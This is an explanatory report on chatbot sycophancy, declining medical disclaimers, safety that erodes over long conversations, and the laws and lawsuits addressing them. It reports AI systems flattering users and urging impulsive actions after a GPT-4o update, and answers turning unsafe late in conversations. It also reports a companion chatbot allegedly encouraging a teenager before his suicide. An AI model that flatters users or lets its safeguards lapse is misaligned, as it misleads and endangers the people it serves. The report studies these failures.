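Companies have a commercial reason not to train flattery out of their models. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people rated the flattering version's answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Ratings like these can also shape later models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers, and that training a model on those preferences can make it less truthful. The incentive remains even though OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. Georgetown Law (2025) argues that companies are unlikely to voluntarily adopt measures against sycophancy that conflict with how they make money.

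But users don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Yu and Rau compared five levels of validation in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) and found that trust and perceived competence rose at first and then fell as validation increased. In Naveed and Fain's study, versions instructed to flatter received no higher ratings than the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

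A company therefore has little to gain from making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but it may lose some goodwill by making it franker. Naveed and Fain's accurate version was less popular. It didn't significantly change how often people revised their opinions on topics such as a four-day workweek, but it made them more likely to lose some confidence in those opinions.

A company that relies only on ratings taken straight after a conversation will also miss slower effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that, over time, flattering chatbots affected how people experienced their interactions with other people.

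Choosing a label instead of retraining doesn't remove the commercial problem. Both explicit labels made people less inclined to return to the chatbot.

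## Which approach survives long conversations, new model versions and commercial pressure?

A fixed notice stays the same until the company changes it, however long the conversation gets and whichever model is answering. Learned behavior can change with every new version and can weaken within a single conversation, sometimes without anyone at the company intending it. But a company can put a notice where few people will see it, as Google did with a health warning in its search results.

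### Disclaimers in old and new models

Some early chatbots answered many health questions with a reminder that they weren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how common such disclaimers were in models released between 2022 and 2025. They gave each model 500 health questions that people often type into search engines and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin), submitting each item three times.

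A disclaimer counted only if the model explicitly said it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't count, because it doesn't describe the model's own limits.

| Year of release | Models tested on the questions | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

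The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025, so the table compares older and newer models, not what users saw each year. The decline was less steady than the averages suggest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average weights each model equally, as the averages for the other years do, the other eight models averaged about 1%. Most companies' models had therefore largely stopped giving disclaimers by 2024. Of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1%.

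For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 models to 1.05% in 2025 models. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of the chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images, so a plain average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%. By that average, disclaimers fell by about half, and Gemini was a large exception.

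Models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Of the three kinds of image, the link was statistically significant only for mammograms. Disclaimers may have declined because more accurate answers needed them less, or the link may only reflect when each model came out, since newer models were generally more accurate and also gave fewer disclaimers.

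The older disclaimers gave users some information about risk. Models included them more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones, and GPT-4 Turbo attached one to 52% of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% of all mammograms. Disclaimers matched risk less well for written questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, even though an error there could poison someone.

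### What later studies found

The largest recent count, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), covers only mental health. The researchers gave 41 models 19 case descriptions, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person affected. A language model checked the 35,055 answers and found a disclaimer in 11%. That is much higher than the 1% Sharma and colleagues reported for 2025, but it doesn't show that disclaimers have become more common overall. Mental health questions got more disclaimers than most topics in the earlier study too, and a few models account for much of the total in the new one. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%.

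Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across companies or generations, but in several companies' products the newer model gave far fewer disclaimers than the older one. The table shows answers to people describing their own symptoms.

| Older and newer model | Said it wasn't a doctor or similar | Advised seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus → Qwen 3.8 Max | 91% → 4% | 99% → 100% |
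| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% → 1% | 98% → 93% |
| Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K3 | 27% → 1% | 99% → 95% |
| Grok 4.3 → Grok 4.6 | 56% → 40% | 98% → 100% |

These models mostly stopped describing their own limits but kept sending people to a professional. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) studied how four models from 2024 and 2025 answered 227 real patients' questions. The models recommended a professional in 97% of their answers, and did so more urgently when the symptoms were more serious. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' test, unconditionally told people to see a professional in 89% of its answers here.

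Even studies that define disclaimers similarly can report different rates. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of X-rays of children's hips, found a disclaimer in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues had found rates as low as 1% to 2% for late-2024 versions of the same model reading chest X-rays. The prompts, the images and the version of GPT-4o could each have made a difference, so a disclaimer rate from one test may not hold in another.

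### Whether users lost anything

Dropping the "I'm not a doctor" disclaimer probably did little harm by itself. General disclaimers had small or inconsistent effects in the trials described earlier. Reis and colleagues also call the evidence inconclusive, but they cite one study in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. None of these counts of disclaimers measured patient outcomes.

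The advice that survived, such as "See a doctor this week," is also more useful than "I am an AI" because it gives the user something to do, as a good warning should. A user who reads that statement alone has to work out what follows from being told they are talking to an AI.

A disclaimer would be most valuable on answers that are likely to be wrong, but models don't reliably put it there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on lower back pain. Under a broader definition of disclaimers that included advice to consult a doctor, 82.8% of the answers to written questions had one, and 88.4% of the recommendations in those answers were accurate. On cases with scans, where the models often missed the main problem, only 28% of answers had one. The study used just five such cases, chosen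 to be difficult, so the gap might be smaller in ordinary use.

*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* also examined whether disclaimers accompanied potentially harmful answers, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, cases with more disclaimers were hardly more likely to have more potentially harmful answers, so a user could not have relied on a missing disclaimer as a good sign.

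The decline is more worrying as evidence of how easily a learned safety behavior can disappear. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify which changes to the models had caused it, because the companies don't publish how they produce these messages. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* describes medical warnings that came and went in clusters of dates and differed between chatbots. The complaint being discussed mattered less, which suggests that the companies had changed something between those dates. If a trained warning about drug doses disappeared in the same way, users wouldn't be notified.

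### An update that made ChatGPT flatter people

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that is the best-documented case of a learned behavior getting worse between versions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, released on April 24 and 25, flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

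The update then passed OpenAI's review. Standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had also helped to cause the problem during training.

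By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized a problem with the new version. It changed the system prompt that night, which was the quickest repair available and, by its account, mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The notice under the text box, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", wouldn't have alerted anyone to the problem because it applied equally to both versions.

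OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and each involved new training. If a company tests a behavior only at launch, the results may therefore be out of date within months. After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over sycophancy even when user ratings look good. OpenAI also said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

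### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

A model's behavior can also change without an update. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

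OpenAI didn't explain the cause. One likely reason is that a model responds to the whole conversation so far, so its original instructions become a smaller share of its input as the conversation grows.

*TAF-MED* (2026) measured a related weakness in conversations with users who said they planned to treat themselves. Each model had 50 conversations, and physicians judged which answers were safe. The table shows how often a model that began with a safe answer later gave an unsafe one.

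| Model | Conversations with a safe first answer | Of these, later became unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 15 (37.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 19 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 26 (63.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33 | 24 (72.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 36 (100%) |

Anyone who tested only the first answers would have rated Gemini 2.5 Pro safer than GPT-5.4 Mini. These models are no longer the newest, and 50 conversations per model give only rough percentages, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

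Training has improved behavior in long conversations. In late 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations about mental health, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in long conversations designed to be difficult, a later update improved safe responses by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

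These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting point. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% safe responses, or from 60% to 90%. A score of 95% can't improve by 50%, so the 2026 test must have been harder than the earlier one, and OpenAI's models must still have been failing a good share of it before the update.

In the 2026 update, OpenAI supplemented training with "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT receives these notes when they are relevant to a serious risk, and OpenAI trained it to use them. This can help when someone reveals a dangerous intention in one chat and asks an innocent-looking question in the next. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so ChatGPT may sometimes become cautious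 because of something the user never said.

Ordinary interface messages don't have this weakness. ChatGPT reminds people to take a break during long sessions, and a rule based on session length works as well after five hours as after one. But such a rule can't detect whether the model's answers have become worse or whether the person is in trouble.

Claude itself gave users similar advice. Fortune (2026) reported in May that it had been telling people to go to sleep, and nobody outside Anthropic could say for certain why. One expert suggested that Claude might use phrases such as "good night" when a conversation had nearly filled the amount of text it can process at once. A company that writes a break reminder knows when it will appear and can switch it off, but finding the source of a habit that a model has picked up takes research.

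### The reminders in Claude's conversations

In its published system prompts from October 2025, Anthropic warned that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." To prevent this, the product could attach reminders to the end of the user's message. Claude was supposed to follow them if they were relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. In a copy that one user posted online, the reminders covered the user's well-being and included instructions to avoid flattery and emojis.

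An opinion piece in UX Magazine collected complaints from people who held long conversations with Claude. They described a productive collaboration that soured once the reminders appeared in the record of Claude's reasoning and Claude became more critical. One user reported that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were, which made Claude "essentially" unusable for extended work. The article has no figures on how common this was, and people who were content had little reason to write in.

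The complaints make sense because the product added the reminders based on a conversation's length, which is a poor indicator of whether anything is wrong. The model could get the same instructions while helping somebody edit the fortieth page of a novel as it would while talking to somebody sliding into a delusion. This is the false-alarm problem again, except that the warnings went to the model and affected users through its responses.

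The instructions in the main prompt could have had a similar effect. In October 2025, Anthropic instructed Claude to remain "vigilant for escalating detachment from reality" even if a conversation began harmlessly. By January 18, 2026, the date of a version included in *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, the Spanish edition of an Anthropic page of prompts, the company had added that reasonable disagreements with Claude should not count as detachment from reality. It had also softened the instruction on how Claude should raise such concerns by dropping the words about not "sugar coating" them.

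Anthropic kept the reminder itself. The January prompt listed it among six reminders the product might send, some triggered by a classifier, and described its purpose as helping Claude remember its instructions. Anthropic also warned Claude in the prompt that users could fake reminders, since real ones appear at the end of the user's message. It promised never to send a reminder that loosened Claude's restrictions, so Claude could be suspicious of any that did.

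In 2026, Anthropic gave developers a tidier way to send Claude reminders during a conversation. Its turn-scoped system messages, a test feature, let a product send an instruction that applies only until the user's next message. The instruction is separate from the user's words, which should prevent forgery, and old reminders don't pile up in the conversation. Developers still have to decide when a reminder is needed. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's own app has switched to this method.

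### Google's health warning

Fixed notices stay the same however long a conversation runs, but the company that writes them can still weaken them. Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. In February 2026, Gregory reported in the Guardian investigation *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that people who searched for medical advice saw no disclaimer when the summary first appeared.

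Users had to click "Show more" and read to the end of the additional text to find a warning. In smaller and lighter type, Google told them that the information was "for informational purposes only", that they should consult a professional, and that AI responses may include mistakes. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint of the article, Google didn't dispute the warning's position or type size.

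This warning fails because someone who reads only the short summary can't see it. Sharma, whose study of disclaimers appears above, told the Guardian that a summary at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from reading further. People who trust the first answer they see are therefore the most likely to miss the warning. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the warning at the top, in type the same size as the rest.

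Google replied that it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek medical advice. It said that, besides the disclaimer, the summaries frequently mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". This is reasonable in principle, since advice inside an answer is easier to notice and can fit the symptom. But how often the summaries give that advice is harder for people to check than where a disclaimer appears.

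The investigation doesn't establish why Google put the warning where it did. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, blamed a product designed for speed rather than accuracy. A company that offers quick answers has an obvious reason to make warnings less noticeable. Moving the warning would probably help less than critics hope, because prominent notices have had little effect in trials. Google has removed AI Overviews from some medical searches, which protects people whether or not they read warnings.

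### What an outsider can check

Reporters could document Google's warning by searching for health advice and looking at the page. Checking a learned behavior takes far more work.

| Remedy | How an outsider can check it | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice | Open the product and take a screenshot | Different designs for other users, devices or countries |
| Status message | Cause the event, such as a failed upload | Events the tester didn't think of |
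| Triggered warning | Send messages that should and shouldn't set it off | Other wordings, and later changes to the detector |
| Injected instruction | Read the system prompt, if the company publishes it | Unpublished prompts and reminders |
| Learned behavior | Ask many questions many times, including in long conversations | Rare failures and unannounced updates |

If a model gives a disclaimer in 11% of its answers, someone who asks ten questions has a 31% chance (0.89¹⁰) of seeing none and might conclude that the model never gives any. Estimating the rate to within three percentage points takes about 420 answers. Rare failures need even more testing, because a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100 conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without giving one.

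Checking trained behavior requires reading the chatbot's answers and judging what they say, which leaves much more room for doubt than checking whether a footer is on the page. Flathers and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers and had eight people check a sample of its work. Two people reading the same answer agreed 93% of the time on whether it contained a disclaimer, but only 77% of the time on whether it advised seeing a professional. In one sample, the people found such advice in 74% of the answers, while the language model found it in 85%.

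A model may also change during or after testing. Only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues examined came in a dated version that stays fixed. Developers can update some of the others without notice.

Researchers usually test models through an interface for software developers, which leaves out the app's instructions. In its January 2026 prompt for the app, Anthropic told Claude to remind people who ask for legal or financial advice that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. Researchers using the developer interface would miss the effect of that instruction and might wrongly conclude that app users see no such disclaimer.

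Published prompts only partly fill this gap. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so outsiders can't tell from these pages whether the long-conversation reminder is still in use.

When the Guardian published an earlier report on errors in AI Overviews, Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal. Even a complete screenshot can prove only that an error or a missing warning occurred, not how often it occurs. One is nearly enough to check a line that Google adds to every expanded summary, but to check advice that the model writes "when appropriate", Google's critics would need hundreds of searches and some agreement about when the advice was appropriate.

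An old screenshot is also still useful after the product changes, but once a company retires a model, outsiders usually can't test it again. Flathers and colleagues plan to release every answer they collected, partly so others can compare later models with retired ones.

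## What do laws and courts ask for, a warning or different behavior?

Lawmakers started with the remedy that is easiest to check, a notice telling users they are talking to AI. Newer laws in New York and California also restrict how chatbots behave toward minors, including how much they flatter them. In the few rulings so far, courts gave a warning the most weight when the user had specific reasons to doubt an answer and never acted on it.

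### Notices that the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts customer-service bots, but a general-purpose chatbot that people use for companionship could fall within the definition.

A company must show a clear notice that its chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was. It must always tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI. It must remind these users at least every three hours of continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

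Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) notes that legislators didn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. It suggests that companies worried about lawsuits may want to show the notice even when many users would realize they were talking to AI. This is an easy way for companies to protect themselves, but it gives more people a notice they don't need, and people learn to ignore such notices.

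SB 243 also contains some rules on behavior. For example, companies must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide, and must take reasonable measures to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for minors. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee's analysis, would have required the three-hour reminder for users of all ages and reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging people to use it more. Legislators kept the reminder for minors but dropped the rule about encouraging use.

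*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. All twelve require a notice that the chatbot is AI, some only at the start and others again during long conversations. All twelve also require companies to detect messages about suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help, which means using a detector that triggers a warning.

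Ten of the twelve add protections for minors, usually "reasonable measures" against harms such as sexual content and emotional manipulation. Washington and Connecticut go further. Washington requires companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user, adult or child, that it is human. Connecticut bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

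The European Union's main disclosure rule is Article 50 of its AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The EU postponed many of the act's rules for high-risk systems that summer, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it left the substance of the transparency rules unchanged. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, though, generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which concerns machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

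The AI Act also bans some behavior. Since February 2025, it has barred companies from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The ban would rarely cover ordinary flattery.

The notices required by SB 243 and Article 50 disclose that a chatbot is AI, but not that it makes mistakes or may flatter users. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" probably wouldn't satisfy either law, because it doesn't mention AI. A user can also know that a chatbot is AI and still believe a wrong answer. In the experiment on sycophancy labels, a banner that disclosed only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect.

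### New York's rules on behavior

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. With these users, a chatbot must not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, encourage the user to keep their conversations secret, or "engage in flattery or sycophancy". The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

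The law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. It also affects some adults. A company can offer the prohibited features only to users it has verified are not minors, so an adult who refuses an age check would get the restricted version.

California passed its own behavior rules in September 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the new law replaces SB 243's special duties toward known minors with a much longer list. From July 1, 2027, companies that let minors use their chatbots must repeat the AI notice periodically in language suited to a child. By default, they must limit minors to an hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these limits. Unlike a reminder to take a break, a time limit does not depend on the child choosing to stop.

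Both states restrict flattery, but they do it differently.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |
| What the rule covers | "flattery or sycophancy" | "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" |
| What the company must do | Not provide a feature that produces it "at any point" | Take reasonable measures to prevent it |
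| Who can sue | The attorney general | Certain public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |
| Routine checks | A state website for complaints | Risk assessments before release, and independent audits every two years |

New York's stricter wording fits poorly with how language models work. Suppose a chatbot gives minors in the state a million answers a day and flatters them in one of every thousand. That rate would be excellent for current training, but it would still mean 1,000 flattering answers a day. If each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million a day. A court might well count violations differently, and the attorney general can issue rules that clarify the law. Until one of them settles the question, a company can't be sure that even very good training would be enough.

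California requires companies to take reasonable measures, so a company can comply even if its model occasionally fails. But a company could also document its measures thoroughly, pass its audits and still have a chatbot that often flatters children. The requirement's effect will depend largely on whether auditors examine the model's answers or mainly the paperwork.

Some of New York's other rules could make it harder to protect users. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's mental health that it acquired in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. The bill has no explicit exception for safety, so this rule appears to cover the notes OpenAI now gives ChatGPT about earlier warning signs. Another rule prohibits answers framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. "I think this plan is dangerous" might break that rule, although a company could train the model to write "This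 plan is dangerous because…" instead.

The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the definitions were too broad and would in effect shut minors out of educational and general-purpose tools. The council represents businesses that would have to comply, but its concern is reasonable. A company unsure whether its chatbot meets the flattery rule may find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to retrain the model.

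### How to prove that a chatbot flattered someone

An investigator can test the three-hour reminder by opening an account as a 15-year-old, talking to the chatbot for three hours and seeing whether the reminder appears. Two investigators could disagree about whether it was conspicuous enough, or whether a short pause restarts the three-hour count, but they would usually reach the same answer.

Suppose the same account shares a poem and the chatbot calls the last line beautiful. Whether this is flattery depends on the poem and on what the user asked for, and two English teachers might disagree. New York's law does not define "flattery". *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy, as saying it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends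 and prohibited behavior begins".

Researchers don't agree on a definition either, so a company might pass one test for sycophancy and fail another.

A regulator could get further by testing for a pattern. It could submit a strong essay and a weak one from similar accounts and compare the praise. If the chatbot praised both equally, the student could learn nothing from its praise, regardless of how anyone judged a particular sentence. The regulator could also ask the chatbot about quarrels in which human readers had already agreed on who was at fault, as Cheng and colleagues did with Reddit posts. These tests measure a rate of flattery, and even retraining doesn't reduce it to zero, so someone would still have to decide how much is illegal.

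Flattery is unusually hard to regulate. By contrast, investigators can test whether a chatbot claims to be human by asking it a thousand times in different ways, and few people would dispute which answers count as a yes. A legislature that wants to regulate behavior can therefore start with behavior that people can recognize in a single answer.

American lawmakers have another reason to prefer notices, which may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than restrictions on what a chatbot says. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court was lenient toward a rule that required advertisers to disclose plain facts. A company could argue that a ban on flattery restricts speech because of what it expresses, though whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech is unsettled.

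### Could reminders hurt lonely users?

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo object to the timed reminders themselves. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper.

The laws are based on the assumption that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it can't feel anything. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo reply that people in relationships with chatbots generally know this already, and cite multiple studies in which knowing it didn't prevent strong attachments. It may even encourage them, because some people confide in a chatbot precisely because it won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen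 the attachment. WUWM (2026) also reports their concern that people may reveal intimate things to a chatbot without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

Their second argument is that reminders can hurt. Some people who get emotional support from a chatbot are also sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called a bittersweet paradox. Someone who feels that only the chatbot understands them may feel more alone when reminded that it isn't human. At the extreme, the two researchers warn, a reminder that the companion doesn't exist in this reality could encourage a user to think about suicide. They point to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

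This evidence is indirect. Studies showing that attached users know they are talking to a machine suggest that telling them again will achieve little. They don't show that a reminder makes anyone lonelier. Testing that would require researchers to send reminders to only some users. One final message can't show that a reminder contributed to a death either. The banner experiment found no sign of harm from disclosing that a chatbot was AI, but few of its participants were likely to depend on the chatbot for company.

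The best case for reminders concerns users this argument leaves out, those who don't know or stop being sure what they are talking to, particularly children and people losing touch with reality. A chatbot may also claim to be human, and a notice from the company may then be the only thing on the screen that corrects it. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues for frequent reminders that the user is talking to AI and that it has clear limits, combined with directing people in distress to human support.

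The break reminder in SB 243 is also useful to a teenager who already knows that the chatbot is a machine, because they may not have noticed that three hours have passed.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to hold them back, rather than an end to reminders, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want to find the best wording. For example, a company could pause the statement that the chatbot isn't human when its crisis detector fires, and show a helpline instead. SB 243's fixed interval leaves little room for this with minors. California's newer law requires only that companies repeat the notice "periodically", so they could choose a better moment.

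### Two rulings on false answers

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled on whether ChatGPT had defamed the radio host Mark Walters. Frederick Riehl, who edited a news site about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and given it a link. It first replied that it couldn't open links. When Riehl tried again, it invented a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

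The judge ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, the first being that a reader in Riehl's position couldn't reasonably have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, but Riehl had much better reasons for doubt. ChatGPT had just responded that it couldn't read the link, the lawsuit was more recent than its training data, and he had seen it produce false information before.

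The second ground was that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. Here the judge considered both the warnings and OpenAI's work to reduce false answers, so training helped the defense too. The third was that Walters hadn't suffered a loss for which he could recover damages.

The disclaimer was therefore only part of the reason OpenAI won. It also protected the company against Walters, who had never seen it, because defamation depends on how the reader understood the statement, and the reader was Riehl. The result might have been different if Riehl had believed the answer and published it.

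The customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, needed to fly after a grandmother's death in November 2022 and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, even after traveling. Moffatt believed the chatbot, bought full-price tickets, and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow the reduction after travel.

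The chatbot's answer included a link to a page that stated the policy correctly, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it. The airline also suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, an argument that the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called remarkable. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

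The customer didn't open the link to the correct page. Participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment usually didn't open such links either, so a company can't reasonably assume that a link will correct its chatbot's mistakes.

Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't decide whether a notice that the chatbot could make mistakes would have changed the outcome. Its reasoning suggests that a general notice might not have helped Air Canada much. Moffatt asked an ordinary question about Air Canada's own rules and had good reason to expect the airline to know the answer.

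### When a warning isn't enough

Lawsuits over physical harm raise the choice between warnings and design more directly. In American product liability law, a product can be defective because of how the company designed it or because the company failed to warn about its dangers. An influential summary of that law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), defines the two as follows:

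- A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it.
- Warnings are defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product isn't reasonably safe without them.

A company can't always choose whichever is cheaper, a warning or a design change. When it could reasonably remove a danger by changing the design, the *Restatement* requires that change rather than a warning that would leave much of the danger in place. Safety engineers consider remedies in a similar order. An older version of the *Restatement*, from 1965, was more favorable to warnings. It let a seller assume that people would read and follow them, which the experiments described earlier give little reason to believe.

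The distinction between a warning and different behavior mattered in the lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed against the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* reports the lawsuit's claims that he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* and that it urged him to "come home" seconds before he shot himself.

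Character.AI displayed the notice "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" in its chats. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Setzer knew the character wasn't a real person. If so, his case supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's point that such knowledge doesn't prevent attachment. The notice also didn't mention the relevant danger, that a user could become dependent on a character.

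In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, including defective design and failure to warn. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, reportedly agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the notice was adequate.

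Courts in future cases will have to distinguish the app from the ideas it conveys, which is hard to do for learned behavior. A missing age check is plainly part of the app. A habit of flattering users seems like part of the app's design, because it comes from how the company trained the model, but users encounter it only as words.

Evidence that warnings have little effect could help either side. To win on failure to warn, a family generally has to show that a better warning would have prevented the harm. A company could point to the sycophancy labels and argue that no wording would have made much difference. But that argument would strengthen the family's design-defect claim, because a company has more reason to change a design when a warning can't control the danger. The family would still need to show that a safer design was feasible, perhaps with a time limit, a crisis detector or a model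 trained to flatter less.

States apply different tests, however. Florida's Supreme Court has favored asking whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that test a prominent warning could help the company, since it affects what consumers expect.

A different kind of lawsuit may lead to more rulings. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. According to its preamble, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
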